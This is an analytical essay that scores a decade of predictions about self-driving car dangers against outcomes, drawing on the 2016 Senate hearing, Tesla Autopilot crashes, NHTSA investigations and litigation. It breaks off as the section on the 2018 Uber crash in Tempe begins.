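# How well a decade of predictions about the dangers of self-driving cars held up

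## What was predicted around 2015, and how it can be scored

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating, using cameras, radar, laser scanners and stored maps. Research teams had been building such cars for decades when DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a race for them through mock city streets in 2007. Two years later Google began the project that became Waymo, which now runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. By 2015 several big carmakers had programmes too. Engineers, executives, officials and journalists were publishing predictions about when the cars would arrive, how many lives they would save and how they would cause harm, and enough time has now passed to check the predictions of harm.

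### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Reporters at the time often called two different products "self-driving". Driver assistance (Level 2) steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Driverless operation (Level 4) does all the driving within set places and conditions and needs no human backup. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

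The numbers come from a scale of 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, a standards body for engineers. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions but may prompt the human to take over, and a Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any weather. Documents from early 2016 can mislead because NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, then had its own scale, with Level 4 at the top. An engineer who said "Level 4" that spring meant a car that could do all the driving, and the definition did not limit it to certain places.

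Driver assistance and driverless cars endanger people in different ways. Driver assistance relies on the driver to catch the software's errors, so harm comes when the software errs and the driver is not looking. Better software can make this worse, because people have little reason to keep watching a machine that rarely fails. A driverless car does not depend on a driver's attention, and its dangers come instead from sensors that misread the street, situations the programmers did not foresee, attackers, and many identical cars making the same mistake at around the same time.

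Driver assistance and robotaxis also spread at different speeds. A carmaker can sell driver assistance to anyone who buys the car, while a robotaxi firm has to get permission, make maps and open depots city by city.

### The Senate hearing of March 2016

On 15 March 2016 the US Senate's commerce committee heard five witnesses on the future of self-driving cars. According to its notice for the hearing, *Hands Off* (2016), the committee wanted to hear about the technology's benefits, "removing unnecessary hurdles" and ways to win over consumers. Four of the witnesses came from companies that had invested in the technology: Google, General Motors, the parts maker Delphi and the ride-hailing firm Lyft. The fifth, Missy Cummings, ran a laboratory at Duke University that studied how people and automated machines work together.

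In her written testimony, *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) supported research on self-driving cars but objected to what she saw as a rush to deploy them. She said the cars could not cope with standing water, drizzle, sudden downpours or snow, or follow a police officer's hand signals. She added that many of their sensors were unreliable even in good weather, and also among tall buildings and where stored maps were out of date.

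Much of the rest of her list concerned human behavior. Attackers could feed a car false GPS signals, which she called relatively easy, and guide it off course. Without proper security, they might take control of cars, out of malice or for fun. Drivers who carried GPS jammers to hide their own location would disrupt nearby cars, and a $60 laser device could make a car detect objects that were not there. Cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers would learn to take advantage of how the cars behaved, to get ahead of them or just for fun. People inside would climb into the back seat when they thought the car was on "autopilot". The cars would also transmit camera images and travel records, and nobody had settled who could see them.

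Cummings attached a 2014 article she wrote with Jason Ryan, a doctoral student at MIT, which made the more careful forecast about driver assistance. It argued that automation leaves drivers with little to do, so they get bored and look for stimulation elsewhere, often on a phone. When the system needs help, they are slow to notice, may be mistaken about which mode the car is in, and have lost some skill through lack of practice. Cummings and Ryan took the pattern partly from aviation, where in 2009 two airline pilots with their laptops open overshot Minneapolis by roughly an hour. They also cited experiments in which drivers of highly automated cars reacted more slowly to emergencies. They expected the public to react badly to a death, and warned that one serious accident at the wrong moment could bring a backlash that reached other robotic industries.

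Cummings sharply criticised the evidence that self-driving cars were safe. Google had advertised 2 million miles without an accident, but she said New York's taxis cover that distance in a day and a half. She cited a figure from the research organisation RAND that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could call them as safe as human drivers. She said that driving more miles in California or southern Texas would not be enough. She wanted NHTSA to lead a programme of tests in extreme conditions, but doubted that it had the staff.

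Chris Urmson, who led Google's programme, reported fewer miles and a worse safety record than Cummings had heard about. In *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), he gave totals of 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode, about half a percent of RAND's figure, and 17 minor crashes, the vast majority of which he attributed to other drivers.

His main argument was that cars that need no human driver could significantly reduce traffic deaths, because human error, he wrote, causes 94% of US accidents. Traffic killed over 38,000 Americans in 2015 and kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. The 94% figure was popular in Washington, and the opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-659*, from that November, repeats it. But the figure is the share of crashes in which a person erred. It doesn't show how many of those crashes a machine would have avoided or how many new ones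 it would cause.

Urmson was more convincing on why Google had given up on shared control. Between 2011 and 2013 its employees drove modified Toyota and Lexus cars to the freeway, switched the system on, and were supposed to monitor it until their exit. Google concluded that it could not always trust people to "dip in and out of the task of driving" once the car encouraged them to relax. Urmson also cited a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study for NHTSA, in which people in partly automated cars took up to 17 seconds to take control after an alert. At 65 miles an hour a car covers nearly a third of a mile in that time. So in 2013 Google decided to build a car that did all the driving itself. The prototype it announced the next year had backup systems for braking and steering, a foam-padded front, and software that waited 1.5 seconds after a light turned green.

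Cummings, the sceptic, and Urmson, the developer, predicted that driver assistance would cause the same harm by the same mechanism, but they disagreed about the remedy. Urmson wanted cars that needed no human driver. Cummings agreed with California's regulators, who had just proposed to require a human in the driver's seat, though her own research gave good reasons to doubt that a bored person there would do much good. She also opposed any certification until the firms disclosed how they tested.

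Urmson warned that a patchwork of state rules would significantly hinder safety innovation. In two years, 23 states had introduced 53 bills on self-driving cars. He asked Congress to let the Secretary of Transportation approve new designs that met or exceeded the safety level of existing standards. Senator Edward Markey wanted mandatory minimum standards on privacy and hacking. Lowy (2016), in *Self-driving cars are 'absolutely not' ready for deployment*, reported for the Associated Press that Markey pressed all the witnesses to support these standards and only Cummings did.

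### Arrival dates, and the cars that arrived

Urmson gave no date. According to Lowy, General Motors' witness, Mike Ableson, thought the cars would come into use in only a few years, though perhaps not fully autonomous at first. Others made less cautious forecasts, and the table comes from a 2021 Gizmodo article that reviewed some of them.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
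| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers by 2020 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, not all of them fully autonomous; cars that never need the driver from 2019 | Missed for driverless cars |
| Honda | 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market by 2020 | On sale in March 2021 |
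| McKinsey | 2017 | Level 4 cars probably within five years, at first in limited areas; validation might take years | Limited Level 4 testing under way by 2021 |

The results are similar in a larger collection, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's chart of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of the 18 predictions due by the end of 2025 had come true. He uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, so it shouldn't be treated as a random sample of opinion. Honda and McKinsey did much better, and both had forecast something narrower than a car that goes anywhere.

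Robotaxis came instead, and later. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By 20 October it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It had roughly 4,000 cars at that point, and it reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites the news site Semafor for that plan.

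Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's (2026) review of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

Chinese firms have grown on a similar scale. *小马智行* (2026), from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, WeRide had a fleet of more than 1,800 at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go service was in 30 cities by October.

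Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together had around 9,000 vehicles in the second half of 2026, less than a thousandth of the 10 million that Business Insider had expected by 2020. The prediction might hold if every car with driver assistance counted, but that definition would leave out most of what readers in 2016 would have understood by a self-driving car.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks took a different approach from the executives. On 1 January 2018 he put dates on a long list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after a successful demonstration, and he set his dates accordingly. He predicted that some events would happen "by" a given year, others "no earlier than" a given year, and a few not in his lifetime, which he ends in 2050 for scoring purposes.

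For driverless taxis he set out a series of steps:

- a first service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day, no earlier than 2021
- ten major US cities, no earlier than 2025
- 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028
- a service that picks up and drops off anywhere within its area, no earlier than 2032

In his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) declared the 50-city prediction correct in the summer of 2026, a year and a half early. He reasoned that Waymo had been in five cities in 2025, would double to ten in 2026, and could not then quintuple in 2027. Waymo had passed ten cities by September, but the dozen more that Herger listed as in preparation would bring it only to about 27, so his early scoring still looks safe.

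The entry for 2032 is harder to score. Brooks conceded at the start of 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He declined to count it as a miss because the cars still stop in fewer places than human drivers would, and because remote staff help them when they get stuck. The staff do not steer, but look at the camera images and tell the car, for instance, to ignore a dead traffic light. The companies do not publish how often this happens, and Brooks said only that he believed it was every few miles. The remote help matters for the economics, since those staff cost money. But Brooks was scoring his own prediction, and a stricter judge might well have counted it as a miss.

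A "no earlier than" prediction holds even if the event never happens, so most of Brooks's list could fail only if progress was faster than he predicted. The list is good evidence that he judged the pace better than the executives did in 2017, but much weaker evidence that he knew when things would happen. His "by" dates were riskier, and he now describes one of them, that a major city would clear human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, as being in grave danger.

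### The truck drivers

Predictions of harm, like predictions of success, can fail because the technology arrives late. The clearest example is the predicted loss of truck-driving jobs. In December 2016 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in the report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. Heavy-truck drivers were the largest group, holding 1.3 to 1.7 million of those jobs. In 2017 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, made a prediction with a date. It warned that if driverless trucks spread quickly, as many as 4.4 million of a projected 6.4 million professional drivers in the United States and Europe could be redundant by 2030.

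The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.68 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2015 and about 2.04 million in May 2023, roughly a fifth more.

The economists' forecast was conditional. It described what would happen to drivers if driverless trucks came into wide use, which had not happened by 2023. Aurora, a US developer, began regular driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston only in 2025. The rise in employment therefore shows that anyone who expected the trucks to have displaced drivers by 2023 was wrong, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trucks did come into wide use. Forecasters can cite an unmet condition for as long as they like, so a fair grader has to write the condition down and keep checking whether it has been met.

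### Grading a warning that has no probability

The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. The test requires numerical probabilities and many forecasts, because the outcome of a single event given a 20% chance proves little.

Neither Cummings nor Urmson put a probability on any of their warnings, so readers can judge their confidence only by their wording. Cummings expressed near certainty when she wrote "we know" that humans will get in the back seat. Her warning that it was "feasible" that people "could" commandeer the cars committed her to almost nothing, since a decade without a single hijacking would be compatible with it. It also applied only to cars without proper security.

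Such warnings can still be graded, though more roughly, by asking whether the event occurred, whether it occurred by the mechanism the forecaster named, whether it reached the scale the warning implied, and how much exposure there was. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or vehicles in use.

The question about mechanism keeps lucky guesses from counting as correct. Suppose a driverless car hits someone in the rain. If water on the sensors hid the person, the crash supports Cummings's warning about weather. If the sensors detected the person but the software predicted the wrong path, the crash doesn't support her warning, even though the outcome is the same. Scale matters because one incident is a very low bar. A single prankster in a back seat would literally fulfill her prediction, but she offered it as a reason to hold the technology back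 nationwide, which implies that she expected a larger problem.

How strongly a harm's absence counts against a warning depends on how much the cars have been used. Suppose a harm occurs on average once in a million rides. Google's entire programme in March 2016 consisted of 56 vehicles with test drivers aboard, and it would almost certainly never have encountered that harm. At the September 2026 rate, Waymo would expect to encounter it about three times every two months in California alone. The harm's absence would therefore be some evidence against the warning now, though it was none in the earlier period. Warnings about inattentive drivers were the first to face a real test, because carmakers were already selling driver assistance to the public when Cummings and Urmson testified.

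## Tesla's Autopilot and drivers who stopped watching

Tesla switched on Autopilot in its customers' cars in October 2015, five months before the Senate hearing. Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla told buyers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but Cummings and Urmson both expected that many people in that position would not do so.

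### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop monitoring a machine that rarely fails. A new Tesla owner typically starts out wary and watches the road closely. After a few weeks of commuting without a serious software error, the owner learns, correctly, that looking away for a moment almost never causes harm. The owner then starts looking away for longer and using a phone. Eventually the car meets something the software can't handle, such as a fire engine parked across a lane. Often no alarm sounds, because the software hasn't detected the problem. The owner, who is looking elsewhere, has to notice it unaided and work out what the car is doing before acting.

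Drivers would stay alert if their cars made an error every day, but not if the errors came only once a year. A million cars that each make one error a year would still make about 2,700 errors a day in total.

Psychologists had studied the problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps and found that they missed more of them within half an hour. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave a person to watch for failures, a job people do badly. Ten years later Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers work at a simple flight simulator while a program monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers whose program was steadily reliable caught far fewer of its failures than those whose program varied in reliability. But volunteers whose only task was watching the gauges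 caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to attend to, such as a phone in the car.

Google had seen its own employees stop watching the road in the freeway trials that Urmson described to the senators. The fullest account is Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), which Google wrote before the project took the name Waymo. The testers came from outside the project. Google told them to pay attention at all times, as Fortune (2015) reported, and they knew that cameras were filming them. One still turned round to search the back seat for a laptop at 65 miles an hour. Strauss, in *Google Reveals Why It Made Its Cars Completely Driverless*, added that the testers took too long to regain enough attention to drive at that speed. The testers worked for the developer and had agreed to be watched, so Google had good reason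 to expect worse from ordinary customers.

Others in the industry agreed. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog quoted Urmson telling the senators that people over-trust good automation "even when they're told they shouldn't". It also quoted Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, who thought that ordinary people could not stay vigilant for hours but a trained safety driver would. Ng was too optimistic about safety drivers, as Uber's fatal crash in Tempe showed in 2018.

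Later studies in ordinary traffic mostly supported the prediction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Those whose car steered for them were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. MIT researchers found in 2021 that Tesla drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on than just after they switched it off. In a 2019 MIT study of 21 Tesla owners, by contrast, researchers concluded that the drivers stayed fairly vigilant and took over in time when something tricky came up. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a study of 21 cars could not have revealed the lapses that lead to them.

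### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving a Model S along a divided highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road in front of the car. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the Model S went under the trailer at 74 miles an hour, killing him. His death was the first publicly known in the United States with Autopilot in use.

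Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2017 that Autopilot had missed the trailer because its designers had not built it to recognise traffic crossing from the side. Tesla's manual recommended Autosteer for highways without such traffic, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere.

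The car's data gave investigators a partial record of Brown's behavior. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time. It displayed seven warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. Each time, a brief touch of the wheel was enough to clear the warning. NHTSA calculated that the truck would have been visible for at least seven seconds before the impact, but nobody established what Brown was looking at.

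The NTSB blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for relying too heavily on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed to the crash by letting Brown stop paying attention for so long. The agency cannot issue rules, so it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and find a better way to detect whether drivers are paying attention. By February 2020, all but Tesla had responded. NHTSA, which does regulate carmakers, closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

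The harm that Cummings, Ryan and Urmson had predicted occurred within two months of the hearing, and in the way they had described. Their forecast was not very bold by then, since drivers were already posting videos of themselves with their hands off the wheel. The backlash that Cummings and Ryan expected after a death didn't follow. Tesla kept selling the system, and in September 2016 it began locking drivers out of Autosteer for the rest of a trip if they ignored repeated warnings.

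### Deaths after Williston

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 despite the new rule, when Autopilot steered his Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and into the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The NTSB found that Huang had probably been playing a game on a phone. At Williston, Autopilot had only failed to respond to a danger, but in this crash it created the danger by steering out of the lane.

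A year later, in Delray Beach, Florida, Jeremy Banner turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before a truck crossed the road ahead. Neither Banner nor the Model 3 reacted, and the car went under the trailer, as Brown's had. Tesla had replaced the cameras and the computer since the Williston crash, but the system still could not reliably handle crossing traffic. Ten seconds is too short for a driver to get bored, so if complacency explains Banner's inattention, he had become complacent on earlier trips.

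Cummings's prediction that people would climb into the back seat came true literally, but only as an occasional stunt. In May 2021, police in California arrested a man for riding in the back of a Tesla with the driver's seat empty. Local police also said that nobody had been at the wheel of a Model S that hit a tree near Spring, Texas, that April, killing both men in it. The NTSB eventually concluded that the owner had been in the driver's seat, drunk and speeding. Its preliminary report in May (NTSB, 2021) described tests with a similar car at the site, where the cruise control would engage but Autosteer would not.

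### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

By 2021 Teslas on Autopilot had hit so many stopped police cars, ambulances and fire engines that NHTSA opened a new investigation. In June 2022 the agency expanded it into EA22002, which covered about 2 million cars. It closed EA22002 in April 2024 and published the results in a closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), and a more detailed document, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

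NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. For 446 of them, from January 2018 to August 2022, it examined videos, data recorders and logs in depth. For the other 510, from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written descriptions, with videos and logs for some. It sorted the crashes as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
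| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver turned off the steering function by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

The 467 crashes widely quoted in news reports are the sum of the top three rows, the crashes in which NHTSA saw a pattern relevant to its investigation. The figure is not a count of crashes with Autopilot on or of crashes that Autopilot caused. Autopilot may well have been working properly in some of the 165 crashes where another vehicle was at fault. The 489 crashes outside the three rows include 75 with Full Self-Driving Beta, a more capable Tesla system, and 131 that the agency could not judge, so Tesla's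 software may have contributed to some of them.

All 14 deaths that the agency tied to its three patterns happened in the 211 frontal collisions, which also injured at least 49 people. These are the crashes that bear most directly on complacency. In 109 of them NHTSA had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

- 10 seconds or more: 19 crashes
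- 5 to 10 seconds: 40 crashes
- 2 to 5 seconds: 42 crashes
- less than 2 seconds: 8 crashes

In 59 of 109 cases, or 54%, the driver had at least five seconds to react. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 510 feet in that time. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road can stop in roughly 390 feet.

In the 135 crashes for which NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. One of the agency's examples is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. Brown's car had hit a turning tractor-trailer in the same way seven years earlier.

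Inattentive people also crash ordinary cars. In 2006 researchers at Virginia Tech, who had put cameras in 100 cars, found that nearly 80% of the crashes they recorded involved inattention in the three seconds beforehand. An investigation that looks only at crashes will therefore always find many distracted drivers, with or without Autopilot. The length of the lapses is better evidence of complacency. A driver who steers by hand can't ignore the road for ten seconds without drifting out of the lane, and Autosteer removes that limit.

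The 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs support another part of Cummings and Ryan's forecast, that drivers would be mistaken about which mode the car was in. A firm turn of the wheel cancels Autosteer but leaves the cruise control on, so a driver who didn't notice could think the car was still steering itself. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied closely, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. The 145 crashes on slippery roads fit the forecast less well. NHTSA saw signs of disengaged drivers there too, but the cars usually left their lane almost as soon as they lost grip, so even an alert driver would have had little time to react.

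NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver assistance and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot was easy to turn on and did a lot of the driving, but it monitored the driver weakly. Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which discouraged drivers from taking part. Other systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" too, because it suggests that the driver is not in control. The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's own requirements for staying engaged, so their complacency was partly the fault of weak requirements and not only of careless owners.

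### Why nobody knows the crash rate

EA22002 confirms the mechanism, but it does not show how often people crash with Autopilot on, or whether they would have crashed less without it. Calculating a crash rate requires full counts of crashes and miles driven. Tesla receives crash data over the mobile network, so it does not learn of a crash if the car has no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. Even with a connection, it mostly receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, and its investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had missed.

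These gaps make Tesla's count too low, but it is probably still more complete than most rivals' counts, because many rivals wait for customers to file a claim. NHTSA therefore declined to rank the companies by their number of reported crashes.

Tesla has nevertheless published comparisons since 2016. In its statement on Brown's death, the company wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles across all US vehicles. A single death can't support that comparison, because by standard statistics for rare events the true rate could be anywhere between one death in about 23 million miles and one in about 5 billion. The national figure also includes motorcycles and old cars without modern safety equipment.

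From 2018, Tesla published crash figures every quarter. For the last quarter of 2020, it claimed one crash per 3.45 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 484,000 miles nationally, which makes Autopilot look seven times safer. But Tesla counted crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, while the national figure covered all crashes recorded by police. If 18% of those involve an airbag, the national figure becomes about one per 2.7 million miles, and Autopilot looks only about 1.3 times safer. This correction is rough, because the 18% comes from 2021 and seat-belt tensioners can fire without an airbag.

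Even the remaining advantage may exist because people mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Tesla also reported one crash per 2.05 million miles for its own cars with Autopilot off but other safety features on. Comparing Autopilot with that figure removes differences between makes of car but still doesn't account for the type of road. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to adjust Tesla's figures for road type and driver age, and found that the apparent benefit disappeared.

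When NHTSA closed the Williston investigation, it stated that crashes had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. A small firm called Quality Control Systems sued for the data and found that the figure had no sound basis, because the mileage records for most of the cars were incomplete. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate had risen by 59%. That increase doesn't show that Autosteer made cars more dangerous, since the cars with complete records may not be representative of the rest.

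Better data exist for other makes. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and an affiliate studied Nissan and BMW cars and found little sign that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that automatic braking and similar features already prevented. The evidence as a whole falls short of proof, but my best reading is that it gives no good reason to believe Autopilot is either many times safer than ordinary driving, as Tesla claims, or many times more dangerous.

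NHTSA is still trying to get mileage data from Tesla. In July 2026, it asked the company for monthly mileage since July 2024, split by whether the driver was using Full Self-Driving, Autopilot, cruise control alone or none of them (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2.03 million cars in the investigation for a software update. Teslarati, a site that covers Tesla, quoted the changes: more prominent visual alerts, simpler steps for turning Autosteer on and off, extra checks outside controlled-access highways and near traffic lights, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible. Tesla said in its notice that it did not agree with NHTSA's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024).

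By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars had received the update, or 98.8% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear whether the update changed what drivers do. On the day NHTSA closed EA22002, it opened an inquiry into the recall, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had already identified 20 crashes involving updated cars. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

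NHTSA then tested updated cars with the driver-facing camera covered. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The recall may therefore have changed very little for drivers who block the camera.

Twenty crashes in about four months is about five a month, down from about 18 a month in the last year of NHTSA's review, when it logged 216 crashes of the same three types. But the 20 were early reports that prompted an inquiry, and the agency may not have searched for them as thoroughly as for the earlier crashes, so the drop is weak evidence that the recall worked. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry.

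### The Benavides verdict and the settlements

Tesla went years without losing a jury trial over a death involving Autopilot, until a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up a dropped phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

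In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake. The jury left most of the blame with the driver, a position close to the NTSB's view of the Williston crash that the driver was inattentive and the design made that easier.

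The verdict may still be overturned or reduced. A judge upheld it in February 2026, but Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

Tesla has since settled other cases before a jury could hear them. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company settled a lawsuit over the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023. In September it settled another over a February 2023 crash in which Genesis Mendoza Martinez's Model S hit a fire engine on a California freeway at about 70 miles an hour. The terms are secret. The judge in that case had already called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to proceed, according to *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解*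 (凤凰网, 2026). A settlement does not establish what caused a crash, so these cases add little to the evidence on complacency.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also handles city streets, including turns and traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a driver-assistance system, and Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), of 2.88 million cars with the system. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports described cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. EVMagz reported that the number of incidents had risen to 80 by December.

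Complacency is only part of the problem in these cases. In a typical Autopilot crash, the hazard was in plain view for seconds and the driver did not look. But when a car stops at a red light and then pulls out, even an attentive driver has very little time to react. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the system warned drivers and whether they had time to respond. If they didn't have time, supervision fails because a driver can't anticipate what the software is about to do, a problem Cummings and Urmson said less about.

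NHTSA also investigated crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine, one of them fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and airborne dust. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, and the system now relies on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. These crashes are the closest Tesla's record comes to supporting Cummings's 2016 warning that weather would defeat the sensors, though she did not list glare.

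NHTSA expanded that investigation to about 3.2 million cars in March 2026, a step that usually comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA wrote in its July letter that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene.

### Deaths in 2026

Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). About two dozen people died in those crashes, Emirates 24/7 reported in *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. Suspicion is a loose standard for counting a crash, and the public often can't check whether the suspicion was right.

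On 22 August 2026 a Model Y crossed the grass median of a New Jersey highway and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver, Phillip Eastman. The police said the Model Y's driver had lost control. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged", which the police had not mentioned. Carmakers must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so that entry does not establish whether the driver or the system was steering when the car left the road. Tesla had redacted other parts of the report. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths with the same kind of redacted record.

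A crash in Katy, Texas, shows that having Tesla's software engaged doesn't always mean it is driving the car. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 miles an hour and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The NTSB recovered the car's data and reported in its first findings, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had turned on Full Self-Driving but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

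The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the data do not show why he pressed the pedal. On present evidence, though, this was not a case of the software failing while the driver looked away. A count of deaths with Tesla's driver assistance engaged would still include it.

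## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

At the March 2016 Senate hearing, Cummings said there was "no question that someone is going to die in this technology". She said the questions were when it would happen and how people could minimize the harm. The Guardian quoted the warning in the headline of *'Someone is going to die': experts warn lawmakers over self-driving cars* (2016). On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving test car.

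### A forecast that could hardly fail

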